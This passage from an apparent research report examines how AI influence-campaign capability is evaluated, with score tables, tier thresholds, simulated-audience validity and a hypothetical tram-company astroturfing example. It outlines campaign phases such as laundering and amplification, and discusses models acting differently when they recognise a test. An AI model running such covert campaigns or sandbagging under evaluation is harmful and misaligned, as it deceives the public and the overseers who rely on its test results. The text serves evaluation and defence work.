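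### Missing measures of reach and detection

None of these studies measures how many real people a network reaches before a platform removes it.

| Study | Account survival | Reach | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik | Not tested | Not tested | Suggests that personas may be unnaturally consistent, but has no human comparison |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | No moderation | Simulated users who read at least one post | Not tested |
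| Usman and Williamson | No moderation | Held equal by design | Not tested |
| Orlando and colleagues | No moderation | Simulated re-shares, comments and hashtag use | Similarity between accounts, but no detector |
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis | Not tested | Simulated forwards and restatements | Five detectors, with false alarms |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | 21 of 34 accounts removed, dates unknown | Votes and deltas, but not views | No suspicion from users, according to the researchers |

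A more useful measure would combine survival with reach. Suppose each of the tram company's accounts reaches 50 residents a day and the platform removes 10% of the remaining accounts daily. An account then lasts 10 days on average and produces about 500 views. If the platform doubled its removal rate, each account would produce about 250. A tester would also need to count the different residents reached, since 500 views could come from 500 people or from the same 50 people every day. The tester would also need to count how many genuine accounts the platform removed.

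## Can a model run a whole campaign by itself?

A model can write good posts, maintain accounts and read engagement figures, and still fail when it has to do all of this for weeks without help. Anthropic introduced the main public test of the whole sequence in April 2026. In this test, a model runs a campaign on simulated platforms, faces obstacles along the way and is scored on the result. By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was scoring close to the maximum.

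Anthropic called that result inconclusive. This seems right on the narrow question of whether the model could run a real campaign, because Claude also played the people the campaign was trying to influence. But Anthropic had cited lower scores as part of its case that earlier models couldn't run a campaign alone, and it can't use that argument for Mythos 5.1.

### Inside the simulation

The model works in a harness with several imitation social media platforms and tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking metrics. It receives an aim and has to pursue it through a campaign lasting several weeks. The environment bans accounts and limits how often the model can act, as real platforms do. In the tram case, the company would state its aim and give no further instructions. The test would show whether the model keeps the campaign going after the platform removes some of the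 fake neighbours.

Anthropic uses two scenarios, voter suppression and domestic polarisation. In the first, the model has to fake a grassroots movement that lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the second, it has to find demographic divisions in a country and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. The second depends more on segmentation, because the model must work out which groups to set against each other. Both scenarios involve planning, accounts, writing, delivery and adjustment, but Anthropic publishes only one score per scenario, so outsiders can't see which stage went badly.

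The scores come from helpful-only versions of the models, because the fully trained ones refuse both scenarios. The scores therefore show what an operator could do with a Claude model whose safeguards had failed, or with an equally capable model from another developer that never had safeguards. They may understate this, because an operator could train a model specifically for persuasion.

### From 70 criteria to 32 points

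In the first version, the score was the average share of 70 success criteria that the model met in each scenario.

| Helpful-only model, April 2026 | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria for voter suppression and 29 of the 70 for polarisation. Anthropic concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most operational steps. It couldn't effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate the delivery of content, or carry out social engineering (manipulating people into doing something) at scale. Anthropic said independent evaluators got results consistent with its own, but didn't give their figures.

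By July, Anthropic had substantially rebuilt the test because platform defences and real operators had become more sophisticated. The model now had to obtain a phone number and an email address before it could create an account, and it could read the replies to its posts. In some runs, the operator changed the campaign's objective halfway through, as the tram company might if it decided to postpone the referendum rather than win it. Anthropic also revised the rubrics to make grading more objective and consistent.

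The July version also has three difficulty levels that vary the size of the operation (how many personas it has, which platforms it uses and how long it lasts), whereas earlier versions varied how much trouble the platforms caused. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level, up from three, and reported the median score out of 32 at the highest level. It also scored three earlier models this way, and Mythos 5.1 in September.

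| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 | July 2026 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 | July 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | July 2026 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | July 2026 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 | September 2026 |

The two tables use different scales, and converting the scores would not make them comparable, because Anthropic changed the environment, the obstacles, the rubric, the number of runs and the statistic between April and July. Opus 5's 23.5 points for voter suppression are 73% of the maximum, compared with 59.5% for Mythos Preview on the old version, but Opus 5's performance could have been much better or slightly worse.

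The redesign seems to have affected the scores a lot. In April, all three models did better at voter suppression than at polarisation, but in July, three of the four did better at polarisation. The new rubric or environment probably made the polarisation scenario easier relative to the voter suppression one, since it is unlikely that newer models just happened to improve more at inflaming divisions.

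Models in the second table can be compared with each other, but small differences between their medians could be due to chance because each model had only eight runs. Anthropic doesn't give the standard deviation of scores from single runs. If it were 3 points, two models' medians would need to differ by about 3.5 points to stand out from chance. Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 by 5.5 points and 5 points, so the improvement is probably real. Its lead over Opus 5 was 6 points for voter suppression but only 2.5 for polarisation, which could be luck.

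A median also doesn't show how badly the worst runs went. Mythos 5.1 could have a median of 29.5 even if its campaign had collapsed in three of the eight attempts.

### What the two tiers require

Anthropic judges these results against its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under Californian and European AI law. The framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation. Other developers set different thresholds for this risk or have none.

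Anthropic says a model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 has two parts. The operational part requires the model to run deceptive operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. The interpersonal part requires it to build relationships by itself, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

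For the tram company, a Tier 1 model would take over most of the work of setting up and running the network. A Tier 2 model would replace nearly all the staff. It would also befriend individual residents and gradually turn them against the tram.

The evaluation tests the operational part much more than the interpersonal one. A model can score well by keeping accounts active, posting on schedule and adjusting to the metrics, although the rubric may also include some criteria for how it treats individuals. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 had shown "operational capability in running influence campaigns". Anthropic gave a verdict only on Tier 2, but this wording suggests that the model would at least meet Tier 1.

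### Less than 10% of what?

The meaning of "less than 10% human oversight" depends on the unit, which the September system card doesn't specify. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the tram campaign has 200 steps, made up of 40 account creations, 120 posts and 40 other tasks. The model does 188 steps, and a person does 12 of the other tasks, including approving the plan, paying for services and dealing with the aftermath of a mass ban. If people did the whole campaign, it would take 100 working hours, 30 of them on those 12 steps. The human share is therefore 6% if measured in steps and 30% if measured in those working hours.

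| Unit | Human share | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting every account and post | 12 of 200 (6%) | Yes |
| Steps, counting all accounts as one step and all posts as another | 12 of 42 (29%) | No |
| Working hours | 30 of 100 (30%) | No |

The same campaign, with the same division of labour, falls well within Tier 2 by the first measure and far outside it by the other two. A step count is especially easy to distort because the tester decides what counts as a step. Posting is repetitive, so counting each post as a step makes almost any system look highly automated.

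The opposite can also happen. If a person glanced at each of the 200 steps for 18 seconds before letting the model proceed, the checks would take an hour in total. The person would review every step but be involved for only 1% of the hours. Whether such a campaign is autonomous depends on whether the person would notice a problem in 18 seconds.

Hours are probably the better unit for estimating risk, because they limit how many campaigns somebody can run. A person who spends 30 hours on each campaign instead of 100 can run about three times as many. That is a large gain, even though the model would miss Tier 2 if the tester counted hours. Someone looking only at the step count might expect almost 17 times as many campaigns (200 / 12). Tier 1 has the same weakness, since "more than 50% of the infrastructure steps" also depends on how the tester divides up the work.

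The evaluation doesn't measure oversight in any of these units. The model gets its instructions and sometimes a change of objective, and otherwise runs the campaign alone. The score therefore shows how well the model does without help, not how much help it would need to do well. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 points, 92% of the maximum, but that doesn't show how much work a person would have to do. The problems that lost it the other 8% might take a person five minutes to fix, or they might be enough to make the whole campaign fail.

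A tester could measure oversight directly by letting an experienced person step in whenever a campaign was about to fail, and recording how often, for how long and at which stage they helped. The result might be "four hours of help in a three-week campaign, mostly with banned accounts", which would be easier to compare with a threshold than a score out of 32 would be.

### Does a saturated test support the verdict?

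Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the tier. One of its two reasons was that the test appears to be saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

The test has little room left to show improvement. Mythos 5.1 could have gained at most 2.5 more points for voter suppression and 3.5 for polarisation, so a far better model would score about the same. Anthropic published the redesigned version on 24 July and on 1 September described it as apparently saturated.

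But saturation alone is a weak reason to doubt that a model has crossed a threshold. A bathroom scale that stops at 100 kilograms can't distinguish someone who weighs 110 from someone who weighs 150, but it does show that both weigh at least 100. If Tier 2 corresponds to a score below the maximum, a model that scores higher has passed that threshold, even if the test is saturated.

Saturation matters if the test is so easy that models without Tier 2 capability can also score near the top. This seems to be Anthropic's argument, since it wrote that the test no longer clearly separates capability levels near the threshold. It may well be correct, because a simulated platform has a limited set of obstacles, and a model might handle all of them but fail when a real platform presents a new one. If so, the score range associated with Tier 2 was a poor marker of the tier from the start, and saturation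 only revealed the problem.

Anthropic also treated low and high scores differently. In July, it took Opus 5's scores as evidence that the model was "well below" what an autonomous operation requires. In September, it decided that scores in the Tier 2 range weren't enough to show that a model could run one. This is defensible if the simulation is easier than reality, because a model that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one, but passing doesn't show that it would succeed in reality. Once models start to pass, the developer can't use the test to confirm the capability or rule it out.

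Opus 5 scored 26.0 for polarisation and was well below the capability needed, while Mythos 5.1 scored 28.5 and was in the range. If Anthropic applies the range to each scenario separately and kept the same standard, the bottom of the range for polarisation is above 26.0 and no higher than 28.5. Only 2.5 points would then separate a model "well below" the range from one within it, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. If Anthropic uses the average of the two scenarios, the bottom of the range is between 24.75 and 29.0, and the gap between the models is more convincing.

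### Nobody real to persuade

Anthropic's other reason is stronger. The interpersonal part of Tier 2 depends on things that only people can experience, such as coming to trust the model or still holding a changed belief afterwards. Anthropic used Claude to simulate the users, and their reactions may not match those of real people.

The evaluation could not have confirmed the interpersonal part of Tier 2 for any model, not just Mythos 5.1, however high the score. Its result for the tier as a whole could therefore only be "not reached" or "inconclusive". Anthropic could have told readers in July, when it introduced the redesigned version, that even a very high score would be inconclusive.

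Gressel and colleagues studied trust in experiments with real people, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasting attitude change. These experiments used other models and didn't involve running a campaign, so they don't show that Mythos 5.1 meets the interpersonal part of Tier 2. But they make it harder to assume that the model would fail with real people.

A model may also behave differently because it realises that the platform is fake. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this problem in Anthropic's behavioural audits, which test for misconduct by the model rather than skill at influence operations. Anthropic examined each model's internal activity for signs that it regarded the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. It found such signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos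 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the models' behaviour.

No comparable figures are available for the influence test, where the effect could raise or lower the score. A model that knows the accounts are fake might take risks that would expose a real network, and its score would be too high if the simulation didn't penalize those risks. Or it might put in less effort than it would in a real campaign, which would make its score too low.

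Separate verdicts for the two parts of Tier 2 would be clearer than a single "inconclusive", which suggests that the evidence on both is equally poor. For Mythos 5.1, the verdict on the operational part would be "probably met in simulation, with the amount of oversight unmeasured", and the verdict on the interpersonal part would be "not tested on people".

### What to do when the result is unresolved

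An inconclusive result can still be evidence. Suppose that before the test, somebody thought there was a 30% chance that Mythos 5.1 met Tier 2 (all the probabilities here are invented). Suppose also that a model that really meets the tier would score in the range 90% of the time, while one that doesn't would still get there half the time because the test is easy. The chance that the model meets the tier, given its score, is then

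(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

With a better test, on which a model below the tier would score in the range only 10% of the time, the estimate would be 0.79. Saturation therefore makes the result much weaker evidence, but a high score should still raise the estimate, so treating "inconclusive" as "probably not" would wrongly lower it.

The sensible response depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. With a 44% chance that the model is Tier 2, treating it as Tier 2 is worthwhile if the harm this would prevent in a true Tier 2 model is more than about 2.3 times (1 / 0.44) the burden of the extra precautions.

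Anthropic has already faced a similar question about biological and chemical weapons. In the Opus 5 system card, it wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons. It treated several models as though they could, and applied matching protections, including classifiers that monitor requests in real time. For Mythos 5.1 and manipulation, Anthropic said only that it was continuing to improve its mitigations while it developed a better test. It didn't say that it would treat the model as Tier 2 in the meantime, or what that would involve.

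There are good reasons to be less strict about influence operations than about bioweapons. A failed bioweapon safeguard could kill a great many people, whereas most influence campaigns seem to achieve little, and other people can expose them and argue back. Stricter safeguards would also hinder honest campaigners. The public versions of Anthropic's models refuse the tasks in this test, which gives some protection if the refusals hold up.

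These are reasons to take milder precautions now rather than wait until the question is settled. For example, a developer could watch more closely for customers who use a model to run many accounts at once, which would barely inconvenience honest users and be easy to reverse. It could also set a time limit on an "inconclusive" verdict. If a better test isn't ready when the next more capable model comes out, the developer would treat that model as having reached the tier. Without a limit, the verdict could become permanent, because every stronger model will also score near the top of a saturated test.

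### The models after Mythos 5.1

Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released the system card for its next model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic reported that in the influence campaign evaluation, the model's helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The summary of the results describes a simulated covert operation, as before, and doesn't mention the "next-generation evaluation" that Anthropic had promised for Mythos 5.1.

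The position of the boundary matters for Opus 5.5. Opus 5 was well below the required level and Mythos 5.1 was inside the Tier 2 range, so a model between them could be on either side. Opus 5.5 is described as "slightly less capable" than a model in the range, which suggests that it is in the range or just below it. Its ordinary version is generally available. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but the same underlying model is generally available as Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

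In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Their system card has a section on malicious influence campaigns, listed in the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Readers can look there for the promised test. The scores and the "inconclusive" verdict above apply to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic may have reached a different verdict on its newer model.

### What outsiders would need to check the result

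The April, July and September system cards each describe the evaluation in a page or two and leave out most of what another researcher would need to judge whether a score of 29.5 should count as Tier 2.

The cards don't include the full rubric or the number of points for each stage. Without these, readers can't tell whether the last few points are for something essential, such as keeping the network hidden, or something minor. The cards also don't explain how Anthropic matched scores to tiers, or whether it did so before it saw the results. The score ranges are much better evidence if Anthropic chose them in advance.

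The cards don't report whether people or a model graded the runs, or how often two graders agreed. If Claude was the grader, it was judging runs in which it had also acted as both the operator and the audience.

Anthropic ran each scenario at three sizes but published results only for the largest. Results for the other two would show whether performance falls as the operation grows. If Mythos 5.1 did equally well with a small network and a large one, an operator could probably expand a campaign without hiring more people. Scores for the eight individual runs of each scenario would also show how often a campaign collapsed.

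The most useful missing figure may be a human score. The model's 29.5 points would be alarming if an experienced team of two or three people got 20 on the same simulated campaign, but would mean very little if an amateur could get 30 in an afternoon. A human score would also help explain the saturation, because it would show whether the models had become too capable for the test or the test had been easy all along.

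Anthropic has a reason to keep some of this private. A detailed rubric for a successful influence campaign is also a checklist for running one, and if it ended up in training data, later models could learn to score well without becoming more capable. Anthropic could publish a human score, the spread of results, how closely the graders agreed and where the Tier 2 boundary lies without creating either problem.

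## Do results from simulated audiences hold for real people?

In Anthropic's test, Claude played both the operator and the public, which is one reason the Tier 2 result was inconclusive. Other tests of whole campaigns also use simulated audiences, played by language models or other programs. Comparisons with real people suggest that simulations can often distinguish strong interventions from weak ones. They predict the size of the effect much less accurately, and can overestimate or underestimate it.

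### Why testers simulate the audience

To test the tram campaign on real residents, a researcher would have to deceive a town about its referendum. The Zurich team caused an outcry by deceiving members of a single Reddit forum, even though no vote was at stake. The result would also be hard to interpret. The town votes only once, so nobody can see how it would have voted without the campaign. Researchers could compare it with a neighbouring town, but other differences between the towns might affect the vote more than forty fake accounts would. Outside researchers also usually can't tell who saw which post.

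The drawback of a simulation is that its residents aren't real, but it lets the tester run the same town twice, with and without the fake neighbours, and record every post that every resident saw. The tester can also change one rule of the platform at a time.

### How IO Factory runs a campaign

The simulator in *IO Factory* has three kinds of agent. Civilians are ordinary users, each with an invented personality and a place in a network of followers. Operators run public accounts that push the campaign. The manager never posts, but reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private instructions. The researchers choose which attitude the campaign should change and in which direction, and a language model chooses each agent's actions from a permitted list.

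A campaign goes through ten phases:

| Phases | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, narrative design | Operators study the population and draft messages with the manager |
| Infrastructure | Operators establish their accounts on the platform |
| Content production, laundering, integration, amplification | Operators publish, relay the material through other accounts, join wider conversations and repeat the message |
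| Absorption | Operators step back while civilians continue to see the material |
| Adaptation, evaluation | The manager revises the plan, returns to an earlier phase or ends the campaign |

A post affects a civilian only if they see it. A judge model then rates how relevant and persuasive the post is, which direction it would push the civilian's attitude, and how confident the judge is in that reading. A fixed formula multiplies some of these ratings by the civilian's trust in the source and by several settings, including an update rate that the researchers choose. The simulator adds the result to the civilian's attitude score, which ranges from 0 to 10. Seeing the same post again has less effect.

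### Directional lift

The simulated town's opinion may drift even without a campaign. *IO Factory* therefore measures directional lift, which is the audience's movement towards the campaign's target minus its movement in a matched run without operators or a manager:

*L* = *q* × [(*A*_end − *A*_start) − (*B*_end − *B*_start)]

Here *A* is the civilians' average attitude in the run with the campaign, and *B* is their average in the run without it. The sign *q* is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the attitude and −1 if it is meant to lower it.

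Suppose support for the tram starts at 6.0 in both runs. It falls to 5.5 with the fake neighbours. It also falls without them, to 5.8, because some residents complain anyway. The lift is −1 × [(−0.5) − (−0.2)] = 0.3. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole 0.5 drop to the campaign.

The paper reports two sets of 13 matched pairs of runs. Each run had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs added 1,000 operators. In one set, the operators tried to raise two attitudes at once. In the other, they tried to lower trust in public institutions.

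| Target | Directional lift | Exposures that changed an attitude | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29% | 1% |
| Raise trust in Russia | 0.130 | 34% | 3% |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90% | 43% |

All three lifts were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), so the simulator would very probably produce a positive lift again under the same settings, but this isn't evidence about people. The lifts are equivalent to 1.3 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale and look plausible compared with those from human experiments. But their size depends on the update rate, and doubling that rate would roughly double the lift. The formula also has no term for forgetting, although most of the change in human experiments fades within months.

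The comparison doesn't show whether the manager's planning helped. The matched runs had neither a manager nor operators, so 1,000 accounts posting about the topic without guidance might have produced the same lift. A third condition with unguided operators would test this. There were also many operators, one for every ten civilians, and the tram company would need 2,000 fake neighbours to match that ratio.

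*IO Factory* lists three limitations. The civilians, platform rules and attitude scale are artificial, the judge model's ratings aren't ground truth, and the results may depend on the model, which was Gemma 4 31B in the main runs. The paper concludes that its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness".

Its lead author, Olejnik, makes a stronger claim in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, writing that the work demonstrates that AI systems can now operate the whole campaign. The agents did choose their actions without a person approving each one, but the software fixed the order of the phases, limited what operators could do in each, and could force the campaign into the next phase if it stalled. The paper also leaves platform moderation and counter-campaigns to future work. The runs therefore show only that a model can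 fill in a ready-made campaign plan on a platform with no opposition.

### Do simulations rank messages correctly?

The most encouraging evidence comes from an archive of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer as the participants would. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain it.

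A model whose predictions correlate highly with results across 70 different experiments may still rank similar messages poorly. Predicting which of two unrelated experiments will have the bigger effect is easier than predicting which of five leaflets about roadworks will work best. The closest evidence in the *Nature* paper comes from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions against each other. The correlations were lower there, but still comparable to those for experts' pooled predictions.

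Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, found much worse agreement between simulated and real people. They first used 15,000 simulated interactions to choose four strategies for encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour. They then tested these on about 1,200 real Americans, 1,200 simulated people with those Americans' profiles, and 1,200 simulated people with invented profiles. On some outcomes, the strategies that worked best on the invented people worked worst on the real ones, with correlations between −0.89 and −0.97. The real people barely responded to any of the four strategies, so the pre-test failed to select effective ones. With so few strategies and such small effects, most of the ranking is probably noise.

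The ranking of models can also depend on how researchers simulate the audience. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The naive persuader came second out of six when an ordinary language model played the target, and first when the researchers also told the target model how its beliefs were connected. It came last when a separate program tracked the target's beliefs and updated them by fixed rules.

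The last ranking is easier to believe, because repetition alone shouldn't beat a good argument in a four-turn conversation. But Moore and colleagues didn't test the six persuaders on real people, so they can't show that the rest of the ranking is right. Their evidence that the rule-based target behaves like a human comes mainly from another model's ratings, which gave the rule-based target 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary model 65. The three kinds of simulated target had almost the same error in reproducing real participants' belief changes.

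### Do simulations get the size right?

Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. The correlation between predicted and true effects doesn't measure this error, because predictions of 5, 10 and 15 points would correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, tested whether GPT-4's predictions for 156 effects from the same archive were within 0.2 standard deviations of the human results. GPT-4 passed on 58. A program that predicted no effect every time would have passed on 72, because so many of the real effects were small.

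GPT-4's predictions contained useful information. They passed the test on 16 effects where a prediction of zero failed, compared with fewer than 2 expected by chance. The main problem was their scale. The raw predictions had only 10% less squared error than always predicting zero, but 66% less after Shao and colleagues rescaled them by a factor estimated from the other studies.

If every simulation exaggerated by the same factor, a tester could divide by it. But the error varies a lot, even within one study. Doudkin and colleagues report these average changes, as a percentage of each scale:

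| Outcome | Real people | Simulated, real profiles | Simulated, invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

With real profiles, the exaggeration ranges from under 4 times for policies to about 16 times for intentions. A tester who applied the correction estimated on policies to intentions would still greatly overestimate the effect.

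Simulated people can also respond less to a message than real people do. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in an experiment that told people 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Real participants' beliefs about what others think rose by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 for Claude's simulated participants. All five models that answered this question underestimated the effect. The same message had almost no effect on what real participants intended to do. Claude predicted this correctly, but a prediction of zero effect would have been correct too.

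Simulations also often find effects where there are none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people. So if the tram company's messages all worked on a simulated town, the tester would learn little about whether any of them works on real people.

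### Where simulated people differ from real ones

Some simulated people are too agreeable. In one of Moore and colleagues' conversations, the simulated target rated the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet at 3%. GPT-5's arguments barely changed the rating, but repeating a one-sentence assertion raised it to 92%. After a short chat, Doudkin and colleagues' simulated people reported using less single-use plastic, by about a fifth of the scale. Real people had had no time to change their habits, and their answers didn't change. The simulated people seem to have given the answer that sounded best.

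Other models too often reject arguments that persuade real people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, one of which had changed the poster's mind and one of which hadn't. Each model played the poster and judged each reply separately. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly erred by accepting arguments that had failed, while GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting arguments that had worked. These scores are low, even though no model could have scored 100%, because some posters probably never read the losing reply.

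The models also responded to different features than people did. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material and by confident language. Models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, and they gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals.

Simulated groups tend to be too uniform. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,052 Americans with simulations of them. Simulations based only on a person's demographics gave answers that varied too little and followed ideology too closely. In the tram town, such simulations might produce pensioners who all worry about taxes and parents who all worry about the school. Segmentation would look easy because the real groups are much more mixed than the simulated ones.

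Simulations match real people more closely when the model has more information about each person. Adding survey answers and a two-hour interview closed 57% of the gap between simulated and real people in variation, 60% in ideological sorting, and 46% in effect sizes, although the last estimate is imprecise (27% to 73%). Few testers will have such interviews with the residents of a town, so they may not get the same improvement.

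Newer models may not fix these problems. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a study that used data from about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. The study found that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that this effect has grown with each generation of models. Models trained on human responses, such as the one Kolluri and colleagues built, may therefore make better simulated audiences than the most capable chatbot.

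### When a model persuades copies of itself

Using one model as both operator and audience adds another source of error, because the same assumptions about what is convincing shape both the posts and the audience's responses. In *IO Factory*'s main runs, Gemma played both roles and also judged how persuasive each post was. If Gemma overrates posts that cite experts, the operators will write too many of them and the judge will score them too highly.

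The adjustment stage can make this worse. Suppose the tram company's model tries 20 messages on a simulated town, keeps the best and writes 20 more like it. Each round selects messages that work on real people, but also messages whose effect the simulation overestimates. After several rounds, the campaign may score very well in the simulation without being any more persuasive to real residents than when it started.

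A tester can check whether a model is more persuasive when the same model plays its audience. Two models each run the campaign against an audience played by itself and one played by the other model, which gives four combinations. The tester then adjusts for one model being a better operator and one audience being easier to persuade. If each operator still does better against its own copy, the remaining advantage is probably due to shared preferences.

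Chen, Chen and Li found that the eight models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so changing the audience to another developer's model wouldn't remove the problem entirely. They didn't test whether a model is especially receptive to its own arguments, so the size of that additional effect is unknown.

### What would validate a simulator

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways to use simulated participants. Researchers can show that a model matches people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. This may be good enough for exploration, but it doesn't guarantee unbiased results. Researchers can also use simulations to decide what to test on people, or combine a small human sample with a large simulated one and use the human data to correct the simulated data.

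The simplest correction measures the simulation's error on a sample of real people and adjusts the full simulated result by that amount. Suppose a message moves 10,000 simulated residents of a town by 8 points. The tester also shows it to 500 real people, who move by 3 points, while simulations of the same people move by 7.5. The simulation overstates the effect by 4.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 points. This works for single messages if the 500 people resemble the town's residents. Correcting a whole campaign requires a human version of the campaign for comparison.

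To validate a simulator, the tester should first decide what it is for, because ranking messages requires less accuracy than estimating how many votes a campaign would change. Before anyone has the human results, the tester should publish the simulator's predictions and the largest error they will accept. New experiments are a better test than old ones, because the model may have read about the old ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the experiments in Shao and colleagues' study in all 20 attempts, although it couldn't recall the figure in the message.

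The human experiment can follow the design that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025, in which participants read a consent form saying they might talk to an AI and were debriefed at the end. The messages should include some that are expected to fail, such as a bare assertion. Another useful check is to rewrite messages to reverse their persuasive force. When Li and Ji did this, the simulated effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the effects on actions showed no consistent pattern.

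The allowed error has to be small enough that a simulator that ignores the message fails the test. Such a simulator predicts an effect of zero, and Shao and colleagues show that this prediction passes whenever the human effect plus 1.645 times its standard error is below the allowed error. Suppose a message about trams moves real people by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.8. The sum is then about 3.3 points (2 + 1.645 × 0.8), so a prediction of zero passes if the tester allows an error of 4 points but fails if the tester allows 3. A simulator that predicts 2.5 points with negligible sampling error still passes at 3, because it is off by only 0.5 and 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8. With this human sample, even a prediction of exactly 2 points would fail if the allowed error were below 1.3 points, so a test that strict would need more participants.

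In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), the same persuader got similar scores with real and simulated people, for example 7.85 and 7.50 on one measure. But only five people took part, and a model scored the conversations. The result suggests that the simulated conversations looked realistic, but it does not show that the same arguments changed people's minds.

Validating a simulated network would take a larger experiment. Researchers could recruit 2,000 volunteers, divide them into 40 closed communities of 50, and add AI accounts to half of the communities. They would warn everyone that some accounts might be fake. If the change in average opinion had a standard deviation of 3 points across communities, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a lift of about 2.7 points. The warning would probably make the volunteers more suspicious than ordinary users, so the measured lift might be lower than it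 would be for ordinary users, but the researchers could give the simulated users the same warning.

Testers can check predictions of reach more easily against past campaigns. They could simulate an operation that became public after the model's training data ended, then compare the predicted replies, shares and account removals with the platform's records. These records rarely show how the campaign affected people's beliefs, because there was no control group.

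### Testing the operator rather than the audience

A simulation can be a good test of operational skill even if its simulated people are unrealistic, because a realistic platform matters more for this purpose. Such a test can show whether a model replaces banned accounts, keeps its personas consistent and follows a plan for three weeks.

An artificial audience can even be an advantage in the measurement and adjustment stage. The tester could secretly make the simulated town respond to posts about construction noise and ignore posts about cost, then reverse this halfway through. Because the tester knows how the model should respond, they can easily score whether it detected the change and how many rounds it took, even if real residents don't care about noise.

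The model should get only the information a real operator would have. *IO Factory*'s manager receives reports on how civilians' attitudes are changing, whereas the tram company would see likes, replies and perhaps a poll. A model that adjusts well when it is told people's attitudes might do badly when it has to infer them from a few angry comments.

The audience also has to be hard enough to persuade. If residents agree with almost everything, the campaign never fails, so the test can't show whether the model would recover from a setback. The tester can run the same campaign with more resistant residents, or with some who accuse the accounts of being fake, and see whether the model still copes.

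## What do tests of refusal show?

Even a perfect simulation of the tram campaign would only show what a model can do. The company also needs the model to comply with its requests, and a refusal test measures whether it does. A good test includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

A refusal rate doesn't measure capability. Mythos 5.1 refused the simulated campaigns that its helpful-only version handled well, while some old models never refuse but write unusable text.

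### Four stages of an election operation

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) presents DisElect, an early refusal test built around the stages of an operation. It has 2,200 malicious prompts and 50 benign ones. Half of the malicious prompts involve false information about voting in 50 British towns, such as a changed election date. The other half involve claims about 50 members of Parliament (MPs), such as an accusation of misusing campaign funds.

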